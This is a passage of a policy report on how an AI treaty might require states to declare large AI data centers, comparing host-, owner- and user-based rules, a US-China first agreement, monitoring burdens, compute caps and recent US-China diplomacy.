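Waltham Cross is the largest of the three and has been running since September 2025, with about 133,000 of Google's TPU v6e chips. The Norwegian site at Øvrebø, near the country's southern tip, is a single building that CoreWeave rents from Bulk, a local data center company. At Sines, on the Portuguese coast, the London company Nscale has installed 12,600 GB300s for Microsoft. Nearly all the growth planned there depends on a second building. In April 2026 only faint outlines of it were visible in the soil, and the analysts take its opening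 date from the developer's factsheet.

The first building at Narvik, in the far north of Norway, had its cooling equipment in place by July 2026, but the analysts did not think anything was running. They expect two buildings with 30,000 Rubin chips to open by the end of the year. Norway's two known sites would then have about 316,000 H100e, more than the 272,000 at China's three. Norway would still not have to make a declaration under a 100-megawatt threshold, because both of its sites would be smaller than that.

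Nusajaya is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, across the strait from Singapore. DayOne, a Singapore-based data center company, runs the facility, which is the only site in the top five of Epoch AI's ranking without a listed owner. DayOne has a second Malaysian site, at Kempas, but Epoch AI does not give its size. If enough of Kempas is operating, Malaysia has two sites to declare instead of one.

The Batam site is on an Indonesian island south of Singapore. Oracle opened two buildings there in May 2025, and a third followed in April 2026, when DayOne posted a video showing fans running on all three. Batam is estimated at 72 megawatts, so it too could be at the 100-megawatt line if the estimate is too low by as much as Epoch AI's usual margin allows.

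### Counting by owner and by user

So far each site has belonged to the state where it stands. A treaty could also place the duty on the owner's state, because international law recognises a state's authority over its own nationals abroad, including its companies. Richardson and colleagues call this the nationality principle and contrast it with the territorial principle, which favours the host. Several governments can have a claim to the same data center, and a claim does not guarantee control over it. With a threshold of 10,000 H100e, the known working sites would give three rather different lists:

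| State that declares | States with at least one known site |
|---|---|
| Host state | Australia, Britain, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Norway, Portugal, United States |
| Owner's state | Australia, Britain, China, Emirates, Netherlands, United States |
| Main user's state | China, Emirates, United States |

The Emirates appear on the second list because of a site in the state of New York. Core42, a subsidiary of G42, leases two buildings at Lake Mariner, on the shore of Lake Ontario, and probably has about 28,000 Nvidia B200 chips in them. At 58 megawatts and 72,000 H100e, it is a larger working site than Øvrebø or Sines. It may not all be in use, since a drone video from May 2026 showed that the second building's cooling fans were not moving. The Netherlands is on the list because Nebius, an Amsterdam company, owns a 50-megawatt site in New Jersey that Microsoft probably uses.

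Indonesia, Norway and Portugal would have nothing to declare under an owner-based rule, because foreign companies own the chips at their known sites. Malaysia's position would depend on who owns the hardware at Nusajaya. Britain would stay on the list because it would have to declare Nscale's chips in Portugal, but the United States would declare Google's chips at Waltham Cross.

The American burden would change little, at least for the known sites. The United States would take on responsibility for about 259,000 H100e in Britain, Indonesia and Norway and hand over responsibility for about 129,000 in New York and New Jersey. The net increase would be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

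Richardson and colleagues examined a much larger sample of 775 projects and found a bigger role for American companies abroad. These companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, which served as a proxy for computing capacity. The shares were higher for projects that reportedly involved AI.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
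|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Among projects with an identified operator, American companies account for about three-quarters of the value, both overall and for AI. They were the only source of operator-linked investment in 26 countries, mostly in the Americas, Europe and parts of the Middle East. Chinese companies were the only source in eight, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. American and Chinese companies both invested in only five countries.

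These shares are a better guide to who runs foreign data centers in general than to who runs frontier-scale clusters. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, and their total of $360 billion includes projects that companies had only announced. The total is also small compared with recent plans, since Globaia's copy lists an eventual cost of $26.5 billion for VNET's campus at Ulanqab alone. The researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects" or partnerships with large companies, which may have favoured projects with a famous American partner. They also counted a company as an operator if it provided cloud services from the site, whoever owned the building. They consider the Chinese shares too low, because projects in China are poorly documented.

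Even so, the result fits what is known about who owns the chips. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That is close to the 72 percent of capacity that has ended up on American soil since 2022, though the latter figure measures location rather than ownership. The five companies keep some of their chips abroad, and the 71 percent leaves out other American owners such as CoreWeave and SpaceX. An owner-based rule would therefore require the United States to declare well over 71 percent of the world's capacity, and China just over 5 percent plus whatever smuggled chips its companies hold.

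The American share is largest when sites are counted by main user. Globaia's copy lists a user for 42 of the 61 sites, including some that are not yet working. The user is American at 39 of them, Chinese at two and Emirati at one. At the six sites outside the United States and China, the only users listed are Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The user count is also the least reliable, because 16 of the 42 names are labelled "speculative". Ownership is easier to establish but not always public. The data center landlord QTS owns three neighbouring campuses near Richmond, Virginia, with a combined 562 megawatts in operation, and the copy lists the owner of their hardware as undisclosed. Under a host-based rule, they are American sites. Under either of the other rules, the American government would first have to find out whose chips they contain, and possibly ask another state to declare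 them.

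## The case for an agreement between the United States and China first

Some researchers would start an AI treaty with the United States and China and bring in other states later. The two countries had 90 percent of the capacity that Pilz and colleagues measured in early 2025, and 82 percent in Epoch AI's newer customs analysis. Of the 41 known working sites of 100 megawatts or more, 40 are in the United States or China, and the other is Nusajaya in Malaysia. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover nearly all the known large sites without a negotiation among almost two hundred states.

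An agreement between the United States and China would also need few inspectors. As Scher and colleagues point out, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Placing two resident inspectors at each of the 40 sites would take 80 people.

Most of that saving, however, comes from the high threshold rather than the small number of states, since admitting Malaysia would add one site. A two-state agreement mainly reduces the negotiation needed, but even two states can take years to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the SALT I arms talks in 1969 and signed in 1972, but START I took them nine years of intermittent negotiation. Whether Washington and Beijing want a deal on AI at all is a separate question.

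### The coalition in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft is the most detailed plan for a coalition led by the United States and China. It is based on the view that no AI agreement can work without both states, so "their strategic interests must be accommodated". They would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would set policy and the budget, appoint the head of the technical body, and approve inspections of suspected sites. Every Council decision would need both members' consent, and either could veto the technical body. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, in any member state, would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site.

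Other parties have much less influence. The Council may invite them to its discussions, and they may recommend amendments, but an amendment takes effect once the Council agrees on it. They also pay less, because only Council members contribute to the regular budget.

Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly as AI changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the declaration threshold at once, and the Council would have thirty days to confirm the change. But either of the two members with vetoes could block it. If the threshold had to fall from 16 H100e to 8 and one of them refused to confirm the change, it would return to 16 after thirty days.

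The draft allows for more Council members, especially states with great power or particular influence over AI development. Taiwan has such influence because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates membership. Scher and colleagues suggest following the arrangement Taiwan already has for nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by its principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

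The draft's staged path to the full agreement also begins with the United States and China, though the draft offers this path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. Their leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. After exchanging reports, the two states test inspection methods on each other. Those methods become the template for a treaty that other states can join.

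Scher and colleagues think an agreement needs more than two states. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect nearly all other states to join because of the two leaders' influence, the security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. States that hold out would face economic sanctions and would normally be unable to buy AI chips. As a last resort, the draft permits narrowly targeted military strikes on a project to build superintelligence.

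This plan depends on controlling the supply of chips, which the two states cannot do alone. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have no known sites of 100 megawatts, so a core group chosen by cluster location would leave out the governments best placed to stop new clusters.

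### Other proposals for a small core

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also relies on a limited group of states that control chips, but it would not put China at the centre. It proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members could refuse the best chips to any country that set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven". Members could then pressure outsiders without first persuading every state to join. For building frontier AI, it favours a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western companies, partly because the largest clusters have become so expensive. It calls a joint US-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable".

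A joint project would require far more trust than a register, and rivals can declare their clusters to each other without building anything together. Still, the paper supports starting with a few states more strongly than it supports starting with the United States and China.

Scher and Thiergart argue that if AI chips were concentrated in fewer countries, fewer governments would have to take part in verifying an agreement. To concentrate chips, they suggest that the United States could deny exports by default to countries that are not its close allies, and offer tax breaks to universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centers. They warn that tighter export controls might reduce American influence over AI elsewhere and speed up China's own chip production.

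Taken far enough, this reasoning leads to a core of one state. Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, the United States could govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. In one of their hypothetical futures, an American company develops a system that can do nearly all remote work, the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war. The two countries then agree on monitoring that applies mostly to American sites.

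Some employees of AI companies support international preparations, though not specifically a two-state agreement. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (quoted on Willison's blog, 2026). It does not specify which other states should take part.

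### How many sites someone would have to watch

In the most favourable case Scher and Thiergart consider, monitors could concentrate on the world's 50 largest data centers. But they think monitors would more likely have to cover much more, particularly as algorithms improve.

The number of data centers that might hold AI chips rises steeply as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100e. Most of these buildings are used for other work. Scher and Thiergart cite a figure that AI used less than a fifth of all data center power in 2024. But monitors would still have to find out which buildings contained AI chips.

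The two states could do some of this for the larger sites without anyone's consent. Satellites do not need permission from the country below, whereas aircraft do, and power monitoring needs the local utility's help. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of a classifier that looked for data centers in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. That is a tiny sample, and the analysis does not indicate that any of the four was deliberately hidden. Satellites also cannot show which model a site is training.

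Hidden clusters inside the two states may be a bigger problem for a bilateral deal. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, though building one near that size would be very hard to conceal. They cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Their analysis also doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the main thing a two-state agreement would have to get right.

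### The remaining tenth

If the rest of the world holds 10 percent of about 20 million H100e, it has about 2 million. That is more than the 1.2 to 1.4 million at Colossus 2, the largest working site, where the figure depends on the date of the estimate.

The calculation applies the 10 percent share, which covers only the clusters that Pilz and colleagues could find in early 2025, to a later estimate of 20 million H100e worldwide, so the two datasets do not quite match. Using the customs analysis's 18 percent instead would give the rest of the world 3.6 million H100e. Either way the capacity is scattered, and Nusajaya, the largest known part of it, has only about 280,000 H100e.

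The protection this scattering gives depends on what the treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a specified size. The limit is 10^24 operations in the MIRI draft, 10^25 in another proposal, and 10^27 in the other two. The table shows how long different amounts of computing capacity would take to reach each limit, assuming, as MIRI does, that chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed.

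| Capacity outside the two states | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 5,000 H100e | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| Nusajaya, 280,000 H100e | 1 hour | 10 hours | 42 days |
| All 2 million H100e, working as one | 8 minutes | 1.4 hours | 6 days |

A single cluster of 5,000 H100e could break the MIRI limit over a weekend, so scattering is no obstacle. Even if the limit were 10^27 operations, Nusajaya could pass it in six weeks if a network connected all its chips and its operator devoted them to one job. Only the smaller clusters would have to combine. A developer would also need data and the expertise to use the chips well, which is probably part of why Scher and colleagues allow the next competitor as long as a couple of years.

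The remaining tenth becomes more dangerous over time. If algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, 2 million H100e could do in two years what would take 18 million today, roughly what the United States and China have together now. A ban on AI research in both countries would presumably slow that progress, because so much of the research happens there. The remaining capacity may also become more concentrated, since Stargate UAE alone is due to reach 2 million H100e by early 2028.

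The two states could reach some of this capacity through its owners. The United States, for instance, could require American companies to declare the chips they own abroad or obey a training limit there. That would still leave out Nusajaya, unless its unnamed hardware owner is American or Chinese. The calculation also assumes that a treaty would not cause clusters to move.

Leaving out a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity would weaken a register of clusters less than it would weaken a ban on training. If the United States and China only declared their clusters, they could continue to train larger models than anyone else, and other states would gain little by staying out. If the two countries stopped training, every developer outside the agreement would have time to catch up. The case for starting with these two countries is therefore strongest for declarations, and a ban would need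 other states to join within a few years.

### Whether scattered clusters could train one model

Defenders of starting with a small core of states can reply that many modest clusters are a poor substitute for one large one. When a training run is spread over several sites, each site usually trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. The updates they exchange are very large, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. But researchers have found ways to combine the updates less often, which makes slower connections more usable.

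Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that the largest models trained over the ordinary internet so far, by companies such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research, used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Whether that gap is reassuring depends on the treaty's limit. A group using a thousandth of the computation of a 10^27-operation run would already reach the MIRI ban's threshold of 10^24.

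Training across a few large data centers with fast private connections is much further along. Google trained its first Gemini model across more than one data center, using chips in groups of 4,096. Scher and Thiergart cite an outside estimate of 12 to 19 groups, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks Microsoft and OpenAI also seem to have worked out how to train across sites. He points to Microsoft's contracts with fibre companies, worth more than $10 billion.

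Much larger training runs look possible in theory. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, with about eight times the power of Colossus 2, across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. It predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts before resorting to this.

A treaty would change that preference because an evader, unlike a commercial developer, has a reason to spread out. Scher and Thiergart give the example of twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each, which together match one site of 100,000. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, too little for satellites to pick out reliably. If splitting the run this way made it 30 percent more expensive, a government set on cheating could easily afford it. The twenty sites would need only a twentieth of the remaining 2 million H100e.

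It would also need to control them, and the reply is strongest on this point. The known clusters outside the United States and China belong to several companies from different countries. Norway's two sites, for instance, probably have an American owner and a British one, so either both owners would have to cooperate or the Norwegian government would have to seize the chips. Distributed training is a more serious threat where one company or government already controls several sites and can connect them with its own fibre. At present, the large American cloud companies fit that description much better than anyone in the remaining tenth.

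## What the United States and China would each lose and gain by declaring

An agreement between the United States and China is possible only if both governments prefer it to no agreement, and each has good reasons to refuse. The United States would have many more sites to declare, but a larger share of what China declared would be new to the other side.

### The American objection

If each known site of 100 megawatts or more had two resident inspectors, the United States would host 74 inspectors and China six. An American official could fairly ask why a treaty between equals should send twelve times as many inspectors to the United States as to China.

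Inspectors in the United States would also be closer to valuable secrets, because American companies are ahead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called keeping that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If a model were stolen, the United States could lose part of its lead in a day. Even without a theft, Beijing would receive the whole register unfiltered under the MIRI draft, including American-owned chips that Britain or Norway had declared.

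A cap would add a much larger loss. The five largest planned US sites should total about 9.1 gigawatts by 2028, while Horinger, one of China's largest known sites, should reach 351 megawatts. The capacity still to come at New Carlisle alone is about two and a half times Horinger's planned size.

An American company that broke the rules would have to hide it from local permit offices, journalists, shareholders and its own staff. A Chinese violation would be harder to discover, so the United States might obey limits that China ignored.

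Some of the case against declaring is weaker than it looks. The United States would host the most inspectors because it has the most chips, but two inspectors cost very little compared with a site worth billions of dollars. The loss of growth would come from a cap, which a treaty on declarations need not include. The risks of theft and one-sided compliance are harder to answer, and both depend on what inspectors may see and whether they can find undeclared chips.

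### China's objection

Serial numbers, which the MIRI draft requires wherever they are available, would be the awkward part of the register for China. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up more than a third of China's capacity. Nvidia presumably has records of each server's first buyer, so American investigators could start from that buyer and look for whoever passed the chips on.

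At present they have much less information. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers had brought computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said the diversion occurred "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted its technology and said it had found no proof that Megaspeed, one of the companies under investigation, had smuggled its chips.

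Senators treated the matter as a threat to national security. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Two bills to tighten chip export controls already have bipartisan support, and a Chinese list of smuggled chips would probably help them pass.

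Declaring domestically made chips would also be sensitive for China. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next main Qwen model on in-house chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. A register updated every 90 days would replace such guesses with a record of how many Chinese chips were in use and which companies still depended on Nvidia. Beijing would gain nothing whether the number of Chinese chips rose quickly, giving Washington a reason to tighten its controls, or stayed flat, giving it evidence that the controls were working.

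The register would also contain locations, which could help an enemy plan sabotage or an air strike. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so disclosure matters more for the small clusters they tend to miss. China's planners might notice that the MIRI draft allows military strikes, as a last resort, on a project to build superintelligence.

Secrecy also helps the side with fewer chips. As long as Washington cannot rule out that China has 2.7 million H100e, it has to plan for that possibility. A verified figure of 1.4 million would make China look weaker in any later negotiation. But it might also reassure Americans who fear that China would overtake them if they slowed down, which is probably the best reason for Beijing to disclose it. China would also get an official account of American capacity and some protection against a secret American training project.

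### What each government would learn

Public evidence covers much more of the American build-out than of the Chinese one. Epoch AI's database includes about 45 percent of the world's working capacity. About 93 percent of the capacity it lists is in the United States, which has about 72 percent of the world total, so the database covers roughly 58 percent of American capacity (0.45 × 0.93 ÷ 0.72). The three known Chinese sites hold about 15 percent of Chinese capacity.

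These shares are rough because the inputs come from different months. Given Epoch AI's confidence interval for the 45 percent, the American share could also be anywhere from 39 to 100 percent. Even 39 percent is more than twice the Chinese figure.

Comparing amounts instead of shares gives a different result. If the world has 20 million H100e, the United States has about 14.4 million, including about 6 million at sites missing from the database. China has only about 1.5 million H100e outside its three known sites. Complete declarations would therefore reveal the location of about four times as much American capacity as Chinese.

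The share is more useful, though, for judging a rival's total strength. China can already estimate the American total fairly well from chip sales, company accounts and permits. Washington's public estimates for China run from about 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e, a wide range mostly because of smuggling. A truthful declaration by China would settle its total. If American intelligence agencies already have a better count, the declaration would mainly confirm it.

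How much Washington learned would also depend on the threshold. At 100 megawatts, China could truthfully declare its three known sites and leave out most of its other chips if they were in smaller clusters. Washington would learn more with a threshold of 10,000 H100e, but the United States would then have to declare at least 18 more sites of its own.

A false declaration would be hard to spot on paper. If China declared 1.1 million H100e, the figure would match Epoch AI's estimate of what China had bought legally or made at home by the end of 2025. It would leave out all the smuggled chips, which are the ones Washington most wants to know about. To prove the declaration false, someone would have to find those chips at sites China had not declared.

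An honest American register would still give China new information, because outside analysts often have to guess which chips an American site contains, as they do at Zhangbei. Beijing would get real numbers for Google's TPUs and Nvidia's newest chips, and would see how much of each company's fleet was already out of date. From the listed connections between clusters, China could also work out which American sites might train one model together, which satellite images of the buildings would not show.

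An engineer who regularly inspected a leading American cluster could also see how its operators arrange the servers, network and cooling. China, which has to build clusters from less efficient chips, might find those methods useful. Continuous checks on how the chips are used could reveal when a company starts a large training run and how long it lasts. If a finished model leaked through these checks, it could be worth more to China than the whole register.

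Which country would learn more depends on how far verification goes. Washington would probably learn more than Beijing from a register of locations and chip counts. Close monitoring of what the chips are doing could reverse that, at least until someone builds devices that can check a training run without exposing it. The United States has more reason than China to want a detailed register with limited access to its computers, which would also suit American companies. China would gain less from such a deal and could reasonably ask for something else in return.

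### Three caps compared

To compare possible caps, suppose the world has 100 units of computing capacity, with 75 in the United States, 15 in China and 10 elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues measured this split in early 2025. Epoch AI's newer split of 72 to 10 would widen the American lead.

| Cap | United States | China | American lead | Capacity to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 | none |
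| Equal ceilings of 15 | 15 | 15 | none | 60 American |
| Equal ceilings of 75 | 75 | up to 75 | none, once China catches up | none |
| Equal cuts of 50 percent | 37.5 | 7.5 | 5 to 1 | 37.5 American, 7.5 Chinese |

Whether a freeze would favour the United States or China depends on how fast each would build without one. A freeze would hold the American lead in capacity at 5 to 1, as the naval treaties of the 1920s fixed the ratio of battleships between rivals, and China would have agreed in writing to stay behind. If American capacity would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, and Chinese capacity only 2.5-fold, the lead would widen to nearly 9 to 1 in two years, so a freeze today would favour China. If Chinese capacity instead grew fourfold a year, the lead would shrink to 3.4 to 1, and a freeze would favour the United States.

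The evidence is mixed. According to Gulf News, the newest American restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that Nvidia has also stopped shipping the H200 and related chips that it had licences to sell to China. A freeze might therefore protect China from falling further behind in the short run, but a government that expected its own chip industry to catch up would still dislike it. If both governments are optimistic about their own growth, both will reject a freeze, even though at least one of them must be wrong about who would gain ground.

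Equal ceilings favour China at any level the two could reach. A ceiling of 15 units would make the United States shut down 80 percent of its capacity without requiring any cuts from China, so no American government would plausibly accept it. A ceiling of 75 would let the United States keep everything it has. China would be allowed to match that capacity and could do so in about 16 months if its own grew 3.3-fold a year, but it might not get the chips it needed unless the treaty relaxed export controls.

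Equal percentage cuts would favour the United States by keeping its lead at 5 to 1, but it would have to shut down five times as much capacity as China. Deep cuts would also make any hidden chips more important. If China concealed 5 of its 15 units, which is close to the estimated share of smuggled chips, a 50 percent cut in declared capacity would leave it with 5 declared units and 5 hidden ones, against 37.5 in the United States. A 90 percent cut would leave it with 1 declared unit and 5 hidden ones, against 7.5, so the American lead would almost disappear without any change in the declared ratio.

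States outside the agreement would also gain from deep cuts. If everyone obeyed the 90 percent cut, the United States and China would have 9 units between them, fewer than the 10 in the rest of the world.

All of these comparisons assume a cap set in H100e. A cap in megawatts would help the United States because its chips do more computation per watt. If American companies refitted their sites with Nvidia's new Rubin chips while China had only Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, equal ceilings in megawatts would give the United States six times China's computing capacity, a bigger lead than the 5 to 1 it started with.

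A freeze in megawatts would have a similar effect, since American companies could keep adding computing capacity by replacing H100s with Rubins. China could do the same only with much better chips of its own or access to American ones. Chinese negotiators would therefore have a strong reason to insist that any cap be measured in H100e, though this would require the chip-by-chip disclosure they have reason to resist.

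### What the two governments have said

The United States and China had held a first dialogue on AI by late September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the White House on September 24, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards while President Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). The summit ended with an agreement on a channel for handling AI incidents, which both governments announced on September 26, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

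The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. It said the two countries would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

China's foreign ministry has consistently asked for a wider forum. When asked in mid-September about American technology leaders' calls to slow down AI development, its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). After the summit, he said China was willing to keep talking with the United States on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*,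 2026), and again called for the UN to have the main role.

Trump's statements have been less consistent. By early October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), but the talks continued. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel on serious incidents, but warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. The speech, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), covered model testing and incidents, not the sites that house the chips.

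Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation, but the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, as noted in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States, Russia and China also made a separate declaration that day, with four main commitments on UN reform, energy, international courts and nuclear security, according to STL.News' *Trump Reveals China Summit Results and AI Plans* (2026).

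The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would check compliance.

Trump added that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. He explained that he saw this as a matter for two countries because there was "no third place" in AI, as quoted in India TV's *'China will take all of them'*. That is compatible with his opposition to global rules but fits less well with China's preference for the UN, although China has also been willing to hold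 bilateral talks.

Chips remain the main source of friction. The United States tightened its export rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and on December 4 Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain". China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, similarly complained in the Security Council about overstretching national security and putting up technological barriers, according to elbalad.news' *الصين*. Beijing would struggle to separate a declaration of its chips from this dispute.

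Some American analysts doubt that the talks can go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results in September may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He says China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the incident channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. He also said each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. A facility register would require similar reporting, and it would hold sensitive information permanently instead of only after an accident.

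Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). As of December 4, none of the commitments reported from their meetings concerned declaring AI facilities, and neither government appeared to have publicly accepted or rejected the idea. The two governments may have discussed it privately, or never considered it. Trump's "joint guardrails" could include an exchange of site lists, but he has said nothing to indicate that they would.

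## How states with few or no large clusters see it

Trump's remark that there is "no third place" in AI describes the distribution of AI chips fairly well, but a treaty might also need the cooperation of roughly 190 governments outside the top two. Most of these host no large cluster. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India have few working sites but big plans. Middle powers such as France, Britain, Japan and South Korea have modest clusters, and a few have firms that the AI chip industry cannot do without.

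### The compute divide

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, mapped where customers could rent AI chips from six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese. In October 2023 they took a census of the companies' cloud regions, which are groups of connected data centers near one city. They recorded which Nvidia chips each region offered and sorted the world's countries by the best chip available:

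| Group | Countries | Best chips for rent | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | United States, China and 15 others | A100 or H100, suited to training | Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea |
| Compute South | 13 | V100, better suited to running finished models | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia |
| Compute Desert | all the rest | none | Emirates, Norway, Portugal, the poorest states |

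The census counted cloud regions rather than chips, whose numbers cloud companies keep secret. Counting regions put China ahead of the United States, with 27 that offered AI chips, compared with 22. The census also left out private clusters and Google's own TPUs, so it is a poor guide to total capacity.

This classification has also become outdated quickly. In 2023, Norway and Portugal were in the Compute Desert, and Malaysia and Indonesia were in the Compute South. All four now have a known working site above 10,000 H100e, and the Emirates expect one with 2 million. A country can evidently leave the Compute Desert within three years. But the chips in Norway, Portugal and Indonesia are foreign-owned, so these countries have gained buildings and jurisdiction over them more than AI industries of their own.

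Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state can enforce its rules most easily on equipment on its own territory. A Compute North state could demand an audit before a company trains a model there, and a Compute South state could at least control which models run on local hardware. A Compute Desert state can do neither. A treaty that governs AI through buildings would therefore give the most influence to states that have the buildings, since states without them would have no facilities to withhold from the treaty.

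### States with almost nothing to declare

If the threshold were 10,000 H100e or higher, most governments would have no clusters to declare, but they would still get some protection. A dangerous model trained in Texas or Inner Mongolia could harm people in Senegal, whose government cannot stop the training, so restraint by the United States and China could be very valuable to Senegal.

The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100e would be harder on these states because it would burden small owners more per chip than large ones. A university with three H100 servers would have to register them and probably move them to a larger facility, while a company with 100,000 chips could leave them where they were. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a report on governing AI through computing hardware makes exempting small-scale computing its first recommendation for limiting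 the risks of such rules.

Poorer states have more reason to fear a cap. If every state had to stay at its present capacity, a state with no AI chips would be agreeing not to acquire any. Duke University's account of a discussion on sharing computing capacity warns that countries relying on other people's infrastructure lose bargaining power over price and access. Without affordable capacity, their researchers also cannot build or audit AI systems.

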